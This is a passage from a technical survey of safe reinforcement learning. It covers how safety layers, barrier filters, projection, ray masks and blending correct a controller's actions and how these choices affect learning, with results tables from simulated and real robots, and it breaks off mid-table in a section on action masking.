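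For each task, the sensitivity network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions and needed only ten hidden units. The experiments then compared three trained versions of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions: DDPG alone, DDPG with a penalty for coming near a wall, and DDPG with the safety layer. The penalty version used the best of six penalty-zone widths for each task.

With the safety layer, the agent never touched a wall in any of the four tasks, across ten random seeds per task. No penalty zone achieved this. In both spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. These tasks give a reward only at the target, and the other agents kept hitting walls and starting again. In the ball tasks, the agent with the layer also learned fastest and earned the highest return.

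The violation counts come from a test episode run after each training episode. They exclude the 1,000 random episodes, which could end at a wall. Dalal and colleagues also found that a more accurate sensitivity network did not always make a better safety layer. When they repeated one random action throughout an episode, the data were easier to fit, but the layer's corrections were worse than when they drew a new action at every step.

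### Where the assumptions fail

**One step ahead.** The formula leaves out any change that happens regardless of the agent's action. For the braking car from the earlier sections, the signal is the distance to the wall. If the car is coasting ($a = 0$) at 10 m/s half a metre from the wall, the model predicts that this distance stays the same, but the car hits the wall 0.05 seconds later. Dalal and colleagues handle inertia by leaving a gap before each wall, which has to cover the stopping distance. With steps of 0.1 seconds and brakes of 5 m/s², the gap must be about 11 metres at 10 m/s and 42 metres at 20 m/s. A barrier function avoids a fixed gap by taking the speed into account.

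The safety layer assumes that the safety signal changes linearly with the action, so it can allow unsafe actions when that assumption fails. Suppose a robot on the centre line of a narrow path can step up to 1 metre left or right, and its signal is the distance from the centre line, with a limit of 0.5 metres. A step either way raises the signal by the same amount, so the straight line that best fits random steps is flat. The layer therefore predicts that no step changes the signal, and it allows a step of 1 metre. Giving each side of the path its own constraint fixes this. There is no such easy fix for robots with strongly nonlinear dynamics, and on three of them in the SCPO tests the safety layer did worse than no constraint.

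The formula corrects only one constraint at a time, so it can fail near a corner. Suppose both components of the action must stay at or below 0.5 and the policy proposes $(1,1)$. Both constraints have $\lambda = 0.5$, but correcting one gives $(0.5, 1)$, which still breaks the other limit. Dalal and colleagues suggest combining the distances to two walls into one signal, the smaller of the two. This worked about as well in their simplest task, although it creates the same kink as the distance from the centre line.

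A safety layer can also correct for each constraint in turn, as *PoSafeNet* (2026) does, but a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose the first component of the action must be at most 0 and the second must be at most as large as the first. The first correction changes the proposed action $(1,2)$ to $(0,2)$, and the second changes it to $(1,1)$, which violates the first constraint again. The nearest action that meets both constraints is $(0,0)$.

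The correction formula can return an action outside the allowed range, and in some states no allowed action meets the limit. Suppose the sensitivity is $(1,1)$, the signal is 2, the limit is 1, and each action component must lie between −1 and 1. For the proposal $(1,-1)$, the formula returns $(0.5,-1.5)$, which is out of range. Clipping it to $(0.5,-1)$ gives a predicted signal of 1.5, although $(0,-1)$ would have met the limit. If the signal is 4, even $(-1,-1)$ only lowers it to 2, so no correction exists. The method does not keep the agent away from such states, because it never computes a feasible set.

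### Correcting in small steps with a safety critic

Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the signal from the state and action together, without assuming linearity. Finding an allowed action then takes gradient descent at every step. They report that this worked but was slow, could stop at a local minimum, and needed careful step sizes because some action components affected the signal far more than others.

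Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, develop this approach into the unrolling safety layer. They replace the one-step prediction with a safety critic $Q_c(s,a)$, a network that estimates the discounted sum of all future costs after an action. While this estimate is above a threshold $\delta$, the layer repeats

$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{\eta}{Z}\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a),$$

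where $Z$ is the largest entry of the gradient in absolute value. The most sensitive component therefore moves by exactly $\eta$ each time, which deals with the problem of uneven sensitivities. With $Q_c = a_1 + a_2$, a threshold of 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, ten repetitions take the proposal $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, the same answer as the closed form.

The layer stops after 20 repetitions, so it can change a component of the action by at most 1. If −1 means full braking and 1 means full acceleration, the layer can take a car from full acceleration to coasting but not to braking. The policy must therefore propose nearly safe actions, and Zhang and colleagues train it with a fixed penalty on the critic's estimate. In a task with a speed limit, a four-legged robot exceeded the limit in 0.63% of steps with the full method, 5.05% with the penalty but no corrections, and 38.87% with the corrections but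 no penalty.

They compared the method with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and with TD3, an unconstrained algorithm, over five random seeds. The cost was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Unsafe steps: no constraint | Unsafe steps: one-step layer | Unsafe steps: unrolling layer | Return: one-step layer | Return: unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% | 0.63% | 936 | 966 |
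| Pole on a cart | 12.9% | 7.0% | 0.00% | 223 | 228 |
| Quadrotor, circular path | 48.4% | 18.8% | 0.17% | 206 | 242 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 12.6% | 6.3% | 0.17% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Driving | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.85% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the one-step layer's poor results to errors in the linear model and to looking only one step ahead. The cost signal probably made both problems worse. Dalal and colleagues designed their layer for smooth quantities such as distance, which change gradually as the agent nears the limit, while a cost of 0 or 1 stays at 0 until the step that breaks the rule.

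The unrolling layer's guarantee is also weaker than the term "hard constraint" suggests. Even with a perfect critic, the constraint would not hold with probability one. The threshold in these tests was 0.1, so an action that immediately causes one unsafe step with probability 5%, and is otherwise harmless, would pass with a critic value of 0.05.

Each decision took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for the one-step layer and 0.5 for TD3. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, still uses 20 repetitions. It trains two critics and uses the higher of their two estimates to avoid understating the risk.

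The closed-form correction can also use a learned critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) approximates a learned safety value as linear near the proposed action and corrects the action in one step. If the critic scores only states, the layer needs a model of the dynamics to predict how the action changes the score, and an error in that model can move the action in the wrong direction. For example, if the true sensitivity of the danger to the action is −1 but the model gives +1, the layer lowers the action and increases the danger. The layer does not need the model if the critic takes the action as an input.

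### Lyapunov layers

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extend the one-step layer to a limit on the total cost. Their Lyapunov function $L$ gives every state an allowance for future cost, much like the allowances in McMahan's algorithm. The allowance at the start is at most the limit $d$, and at every state the policy must satisfy

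$$c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(s')\bigr] \le L(s).$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly from the starting state shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $d$.

The allowance comes from a policy already known to meet the limit, usually the one before the latest update. It equals that policy's expected future cost plus a share of the unused budget. If the limit is 10, the old policy's expected cost is 8 and the discount factor is 0.99, an equal share for every step is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. The new action's expected cost may therefore exceed that of the old policy's action by at most 0.02. Because this limit applies to a single action, a linear approximation turns it into a closed-form correction like the one above.

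The layer corrects individual actions, but it enforces only a constraint on expected cost. Chow and colleagues report that it balances performance and constraint satisfaction better than CPO and a Lagrangian method, both on simulated robots and in indoor navigation with a real robot. They claim safety throughout training if approximation errors are ignored, but Zhao and colleagues consider these errors too large to ignore for most Lyapunov constraints.

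Control engineers more often use Lyapunov functions to make a system settle at a target. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) learns such a function $V$, requires $V$ to shrink at a minimum rate, and corrects motor torques with the same formula that Dalal and colleagues use.

### Solving the full problem inside the network

When several constraints are active at once, the layer can run a general solver for quadratic programs. OptLayer puts such a solver inside the policy network. It can handle action limits and corners where constraints meet, but it has to run an iterative algorithm for every action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that OptLayer still needs a linear model and linear constraints.

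*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the allowed set of actions using a barrier condition built around a backup policy. The environment receives only corrected actions. The solver is differentiable, so the policy's gradient can account for the correction during training.

A solver cannot correct an action if the allowed set is empty. Krasowski and colleagues describe one way to handle this, which is to plan a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The simulated full stop for the braking car was a simple case. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one.

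The nearest safe action is not always the most rewarding. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) argues that the usual layer ignores long-term performance, and weights the distance by how sharply the expected return falls in each direction. In the $(1,1)$ example, suppose deviations in the first component lose nine times as much reward as equal deviations in the second. The usual layer changes the action to $(0.5,0.5)$, with a loss of $9 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$. The weighted layer changes it to $(0.9,0.1)$, with a loss of $9 \times 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9$.

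### Other ways to override an action

An agent can also replace a forbidden action without looking for the nearest allowed one. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and can choose any acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s². With $\alpha = 1$, the barrier condition allows only accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s².

| Method | Policy proposes +3 (forbidden) | Policy proposes −1 (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
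| Nearest allowed action | 0 | −1 |
| Backup action | −5 | −1 |
| Resampling | New draws until one is 0 or lower | −1 |
| Ray mask | −0.67 | −2 |

A backup action is the simplest to compute, since the designer needs only one safe action in each state. It can be far from the action the policy chose, as full braking is here. Recovery RL learns the backup as a second policy, which takes over when a safety critic's estimate of risk is too high. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 15.1% of its steps were unsafe on the speed-limit task and 0.1% on the pole task. They attribute its weaknesses mainly to errors in the critic, and say the two policies can also work against each other and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region.

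Resampling preserves the policy's relative probabilities among the allowed actions. But if only 2% of the sampled actions are allowed, it needs 50 samples on average, and in a state with no allowed actions it never finishes. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use a critic trained to overestimate risk, and prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. This makes the constraints likely, but not certain, to hold during training.

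The ray mask, which Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the allowed set. If $z$ is the centre of the allowed set, it maps every proposed action $a$ to

$$z + \frac{\ell_{\text{allowed}}}{\ell_{\text{all}}}\,(a - z),$$

where $\ell_{\text{allowed}}$ and $\ell_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $z$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the full range. For the car, $z$ is −2.5. Upwards, the allowed set ends after 2.5 and the full range after 7.5, so the mask divides upward distances by three. A proposal of +3 is 5.5 above the centre and becomes $-2.5 + 5.5/3 \approx -0.67$. Different proposals always lead to different actions, but the mask also changes some proposals that were already allowed. It needs a convex allowed set whose centre and edges the computer can find,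 so it cannot handle a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

Stolz and colleagues compared the ray mask with replacing forbidden actions by random allowed ones, using PPO and ten seeds per task. When an agent had to reach a goal around an obstacle, the ray mask had a return of −20 and random replacement had −60. On two quadrotor tasks they were about equal. On a walking robot with a power limit, the ray mask had a return of 1,942 and random replacement had 235, although results varied widely between runs. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking is better unless the allowed set is a small part of the range of possible actions. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, since masking had the higher return there even though over 92% of the robot's possible actions broke the power limit.

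They also tested a mask that keeps the policy's relative probabilities inside the allowed set and sets the rest to zero, which has the same effect as resampling. They approximated it with a random walk inside the set. On the walking robot this took about 170 times as long as PPO without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask, so they left it out of that test.

### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

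Krasowski and colleagues tested three kinds of correction under the same safety check: replacement (by a random safe action or a backup controller), projection to the nearest safe action, and masking. They computed in advance a set of states in which a controller can keep the system despite bounded disturbances. An action passes the check only if it is certain to lead back into this set. The check may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, provided that the model covers everything the real system can do.

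The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane, at a fixed point. No corrected agent had any violations. Differences in reward were clearer on the quadrotor task. The table gives the average reward over 30 test episodes for agents that learned from the actions they proposed. Values nearer zero are better.

| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
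|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Backup controller | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Nearest safe action | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Mask | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without correction, the violation rate was 94% for PPO with continuous actions and 95% for TD3. PPO with discrete actions had no violations and got its best reward without correction, so the corrections did not help it in these test episodes.

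Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement works best on average over the five algorithms they tried, which also included SAC and DQN. But the ranking changes from column to column, and many of the gaps are no larger than the standard deviations, which for PPO were mostly around 0.1. The mask was also crude, because it could represent the allowed set only as a box with the same centre as the full range. Stolz and colleagues found that boxes often failed altogether on their version of this task.

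Projection corrected the agent much more often than random replacement did. With SAC, projection changed 52% of the actions and earned a reward of −0.20, while random replacement changed 5% and earned −0.15. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the nearest safe action lies on the edge of the allowed set, which often leaves a smaller allowed set at the next step, so a few corrections in a row leave the agent very little choice. Small numerical errors at the edge can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so projection still needs a backup controller. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a planner of the kind described above, and suggest that future versions aim for a point some distance inside the set.

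## What does correcting actions do to learning?

A corrected agent proposes one action and carries out another. The learning algorithm has to credit the result to one of the two, and this choice affects what the agent can learn from its corrections.

### Filter in the environment or filter in the policy

An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the environment changes it, and the algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action. Standard algorithms work this way without modification. Alternatively, the engineer can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the corrected action is the policy's output and training passes gradients back through the correction.

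Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare the two setups for filters that choose the nearest safe action. They study actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates the return $Q$ after an action. Let $\pi_\theta(s)$ be the action that a deterministic policy with weights $\theta$ proposes in state $s$, and let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the filter's correction of an action $a$. With the filter in the environment, training moves the weights along

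$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}(s,a)\bigr], \qquad a = \pi_\theta(s).$$

With the filter in the policy, it moves them along

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{a^*} Q_{\text{pol}}(s,a^*)\bigr], \qquad a^* = \Phi(s,a).$$

The extra factor $\nabla_a\Phi$ is the filter's Jacobian, the matrix of how each component of the corrected action changes with each component of the proposal. The critics also differ, in that $Q_{\text{env}}$ scores proposals, safe or unsafe, while $Q_{\text{pol}}$ scores only safe actions.

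Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value functions of the two setups coincide. In both, the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the corrected action determines the reward and the next state, so the same weights produce the same behaviour. Any policy over safe actions also has a counterpart that proposes the same actions, which the filter does not change. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action, and that the agent stays in states with at least one safe action. The result does not establish whether training finds the optimum.

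For some algorithms the two setups are also identical in practice. A2C, a standard algorithm with a stochastic policy, trains a critic that scores states instead of actions. It makes a proposed action more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted, so it needs no gradient through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if both setups start from the same weights, every A2C update is the same in both.

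### Action aliasing

With sensitivity $g = (1,1)$, a signal of 0 and a limit of 1, the safety layer from the previous section corrects $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and every proposal between them to $(0.5,0.5)$. Correcting different proposals to the same action is called action aliasing. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn that one was closer to being safe than another.

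For any proposal that the layer corrects, its Jacobian is

$$\nabla_a\Phi = I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g\cdot g} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1)$, the direction in which the two proposals differ, gives $(0,0)$, while multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$. The layer therefore preserves differences along the edge of the safe set and removes differences perpendicular to it.

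Suppose the return is $-(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, so that the best action is $(0,0)$, well inside the safe set. The policy proposes $(1,1)$ and the agent executes $(0.5,0.5)$, for a return of −0.5. Lowering both components would help, but neither setup finds this out:

- With the filter in the environment, the correct critic value is −0.5 at $(1,1)$, at $(2,2)$ and everywhere between. The critic is flat in the direction that matters, so it gives the policy no reason to move.
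- With the filter in the policy, the critic has the right slope at the executed action, $(-1,-1)$. The Jacobian then turns this slope into $(0,0)$ before it reaches the policy.

If the critics were exact, the two setups would always produce the same gradient, because $Q_{\text{env}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{pol}}(s,\Phi(s,a))$ and the chain rule supplies the Jacobian. A learned critic is inexact, which can help when the filter is in the environment. A neural network tends to smooth the edge of the flat region, and the remaining slope can lead the policy back into the safe set. When the filter is in the policy, its Jacobian always removes the gradient in that direction, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in that setup.

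The whole gradient vanishes at a corner, where the filter enforces two limits at once on a two-component action. It also vanishes when the filter enforces a limit on an action with a single component. For example, when the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the barrier filter with $\alpha = 1$ changes every positive acceleration to 0, so no gradient reaches a policy that outputs one.

### Ways to restore the gradient

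The most common remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\|a - \Phi(s,a)\|^2.$$

With a weight of $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.5 for proposing $(1,1)$ and 4.5 for proposing $(2,2)$, so the critic is no longer flat. Since the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns whether an action leads to more corrections later. In principle, the penalty need not reduce task reward, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself, without changing the actions it executes. In practice, policies explore by adding random noise to their actions. Near the edge of the safe set, some noisy proposals fall outside it, so the penalty may push the policy further inside than the task requires.

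A reward penalty does not help when the filter is in the policy, because the Jacobian still removes the same direction from the gradient. Researchers instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, which bypasses the Jacobian. This pulls $(1,1)$ towards $(0.5,0.5)$. The loss can bring a proposal to the edge but not into the interior, because the pull weakens near the edge and the loss does not include later corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* calls a loss of this kind an anticipation loss. Its filter uses a linear approximation near the proposal, which is more accurate when corrections are small.

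Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that takes the proposed action and estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties. The policy follows two gradients, one from the task critic through the filter and one directly from the penalty critic. This gives the filter-in-policy setup the same long-term information that a reward penalty gives the filter-in-environment setup.

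*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) trains the policy without using the filter's gradient. Starting from the corrected action, the method finds the allowed action farthest in the direction of the critic's slope, moves a small part of the way towards it, and trains the policy to output the result. In the example, if each component must lie between −2 and 2, the slope $(-1,-1)$ leads to $(-2,-2)$, and moving one tenth of the way there gives $(0.25,0.25)$. Without constraints the method is the same as DDPG, as *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) notes.

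### Which setup learns better?

Markgraf and colleagues tested both setups with TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and with A2C. The agents balanced a pendulum, balanced a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steered a point-like robot to a goal behind obstacles, and ran a building's battery and heat pump. Each setting had seven training runs. The table gives TD3's average return; values nearer zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four weights, which slightly favours the remedies.

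| Task | Environment: no remedy | Environment: reward penalty | Policy: no remedy | Policy: extra loss | Policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several filter-in-policy runs never converged. With a remedy, one of the two improved filter-in-policy versions always did at least as well in statistical tests as the filter-in-environment setup with a penalty. The standard deviations are large, often 10 to 20 on the quadrotor and navigation tasks, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

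The best remedy depended on where the best safe action lies. In the balancing tasks, that action is usually inside the safe set, and the penalty critic did better. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is usually on the edge of that set, and the extra loss was enough.

Training with the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, because every update requires differentiating the solution of an optimisation problem. A safety layer with a closed-form solution would avoid most of this extra time.

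With A2C the two setups gave identical results, as the proof implies. On the pendulum, the agent without a remedy triggered the filter 170 times per episode and had an average return of −177. A reward penalty raised the return to −25, and the extra loss, applied to the policy's average action, raised it to −7. On the navigation task every remedy made A2C worse. With a weight of 1 or more, the reward penalty lowered the return from −19 to −50 or below, and the agent triggered the filter more often than without a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing task reward against safety.

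### Gradients through a simulator

The algorithms above estimate from sampled rewards how a change in the action would change the return. A differentiable simulator lets an algorithm calculate this effect directly by differentiating the simulated physics. The chain rule then includes the filter, so the filter's Jacobian multiplies every gradient.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system with SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through short stretches of simulation. They compared projection to the nearest safe action with the ray mask, which shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the safe set. They proved that the Jacobian of the projection loses at least one direction whenever the projection corrects an action, while the ray mask's Jacobian loses none. The ray mask still weakens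 the gradient. For the car, it divided upward distances by three, so a change in a proposal to speed up has a third of its original effect.

| Task | SHAC without filter | With projection | With ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Battery and heat pump | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

These averages cover ten runs per setting but leave out runs that never converged. On the pendulum, which has a one-component action, two of the ten runs with projection got stuck, compared with one without a filter and none with the ray mask. On the quadrotor, both filters made learning worse. On the energy task they helped, possibly because weaker gradients made learning more stable in a noisy environment. But other algorithms did far better on that task, with SAC and the ray mask reaching −1,843.

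Walter and colleagues then modified both filters. Adding the squared correction to the loss made projection perform as well as unfiltered training. For the ray mask, they tried a curved version that changes safe actions less. If the car's policy proposes −1 m/s², which is safe, the original mask changes it to −2 and the curved one to about −1.15. But the curve is almost flat for unsafe proposals, with a slope of about 0.05 at +3, compared with 0.33 for the original mask. Without the extra loss term, the curved mask did worse than projection on the balancing tasks. With it, the curved mask had the best quadrotor result of all the filters, and all ten runs converged.

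They also tried ignoring the ray mask's Jacobian and passing the gradient back unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, but up to two of the ten runs got stuck on each task. The shortcut updates the policy in the right direction only if the most rewarding action is safe.

This shortcut did much worse in a second experiment. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to navigate with a closed-form filter that checks whether the robot could still stop without a collision. The critic learned from the executed actions, and gradients passed through the filter. In an environment very different from the one used for training, the robot reached its goal in 61.4% of attempts. When they replaced the filter's true Jacobian with the identity matrix during training, success fell to 6.2%.

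The safety layer example suggests a reason. Suppose the return rises with $a_1 + a_2$, so the best safe actions lie on the edge of the safe set. An unchanged gradient then keeps pushing the proposal outwards, from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ and beyond, while the executed action stays at $(0.5,0.5)$. The true Jacobian removes this useless push. Removing part of the gradient does harm only when that part points into the safe set, and the extra loss deals with that case.

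### Why a policy may keep triggering its filter

Training without a filter and adding one afterwards could avoid these problems, but it can cause jerky motion, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the car's policy learns in a simulator that the fastest safe approach is to hold 10 m/s until 10 metres from the wall and then brake fully. A barrier filter with $\alpha = 0.5$ requires the car to start braking 30 metres away. Once the filter has slowed the car, the policy's action is to accelerate back to the 10 m/s it learned to hold. The filter overrides that action, and the same thing happens at the next step.

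Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted space. Their filter plans ahead and allows an action only if a safe route to a known safe set still exists. The standard version of PPO trained without the filter, with or without a penalty for violations. The filtered version corrected every action, penalised the squared correction, and started each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The table gives average returns over five training runs, out of a maximum of 250.

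| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Standard, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

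Training with the filter gave the best return on the filtered system, though its lead over the best standard policy was small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. The advantage over standard training without a penalty was clearer on a real drone. In five flights each, the policy trained with the filter averaged 316 out of 375, and the standard policy trained without a penalty averaged 264. A standard policy trained with a violation penalty averaged 312.

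The column without a filter shows how much a policy can come to depend on the filter. With a small correction penalty, the policy learned to propose actions that worked only after correction, and its return collapsed without the filter. Larger penalties removed most of this dependence and made the flight smoother. However, every policy still violated the constraints when it flew without the filter, including those trained with the largest penalties.

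This dependence is harmless if the filter stays on, and some researchers omit penalties. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy on reward alone inside the filtered system and lets it adapt to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter on each policy in training and in use, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

### Taking the filter away

A safety filter can be too slow, or need too much information, to run in deployment. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives the example of a team of 20 robots. Their joint filter needs every robot's position and proposed action and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, while a separate policy for each robot takes 0.6 milliseconds.

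The simplest approach is to train with the filter and then remove it. When Gadipudi and colleagues did this with SAC, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter made unsafe proposals look harmless during training, so the critic overvalued them. It also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of recovering from one.

*CBF-RL* (2025) adds a reward term based on the barrier function, which steers the policy away from actions that the filter would correct. It reports that after this training a robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests of this approach, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but the rate reached 44% with three robots and four obstacles when each robot sensed only its surroundings.

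Gadipudi and colleagues make two changes instead. First, they train the critic only on executed actions, and training never uses its value estimates for any others. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related argument for crediting the executed action, because that action produced the recorded next state. Second, they distill the filter into the policy by generating artificial states in which robots are about to collide, computing the filter's correction in each, and training the policy to imitate those corrections.

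In 1,800 test episodes with local sensing, these policies ran without a filter and had no collisions, and at least 93% of robots reached their goals. Versions that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that, for robots that set their velocity directly, the policy's errors obey the same kind of bound as disturbances to a barrier filter. If the policy never lets the barrier fall more than $\bar\nu$ faster than the filter would allow, the barrier stays above $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, which a safety margin can absorb. The error on the training states bounds the probability of a collision only if those states cover the ones the robots meet in use, and even then the probability is not zero.

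### Blending instead of switching

A filter that replaces every forbidden action with one backup action causes the most severe aliasing, because all proposals that trigger it lead to the same result. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual mixture of the proposal and the backup action:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}.$$

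The weight $\lambda$ on the backup action is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. Suppose the car's policy proposes +3 m/s² and the backup action is −5 m/s². With $\lambda = 0.25$, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². Different proposals still lead to different actions, so the gradient keeps every direction and is only scaled by $1-\lambda$. The random variation in the policy's actions shrinks by the same factor, so the agent explores less near the boundary. A small network learns how sharply $\lambda$ should rise. At the boundary, the backup action fully replaces the proposal, so the gradient vanishes, as it does with a switch.

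AutoSafe had no violations on four simulated tasks with five seeds each. The table compares it with a filter that has the same backup controller but switches abruptly.

| Task | Switching: return | Switching: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood sugar control | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
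| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

Most of the advantage comes from the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference is well within the standard deviations, and switching did slightly better at controlling blood sugar.

A further experiment on the cart shows how switching can stall learning. The backup controller always returned the cart to the centre, while the task was to hold it at the centre or at 0.1 or 0.2 metres to one side. Switching worked when the task's target was the centre. With the other two targets, the agent triggered the backup less often at first, but after about 20,000 steps the rate stopped falling and the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the agent relied on the backup less and less for all three targets.

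Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole system three times without a violation-prone switch, running the policy on a small onboard computer at 50 steps per second. Like the switching filter, AutoSafe needs a backup controller and a region where that controller is certain to keep the system safe. Engineers have to compute both from a model beforehand.

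## When is it right to mask out invalid actions?

The filters in the previous sections change an action after the policy proposes it. An action mask instead gives forbidden actions probability zero before the policy samples, so the agent always carries out the action it chose, and there is no action aliasing. If the mask is correct, the agent never takes a forbidden action, even during training. Masking is simplest when the list of actions is finite and a program can check each one.

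### The softmax and its gradient

A policy network for such tasks outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, which turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities. A mask replaces the logits of forbidden actions by minus infinity, or by a very large negative number such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The allowed actions then share all the probability in their original proportions:

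$$\pi'(i) = \frac{m_i\,e^{l_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{l_j}},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. With a logit of $-10^8$, the exponential is too small for a computer to represent, so the probability is exactly zero. A milder value is not enough for an almost-sure constraint. If three allowed logits are 1 and the forbidden one is −20, the agent still takes the forbidden action about 2.5 times in ten billion.

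Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show what masking does to learning in an example with four actions, all with logit 1. Policy gradient algorithms raise the log-probability of the sampled action in proportion to its return. For a softmax, the gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $1 - \pi(i)$ for the sampled action and $-\pi(i)$ for the others, times the return. Suppose the agent samples action 1 and the return is 1:

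| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
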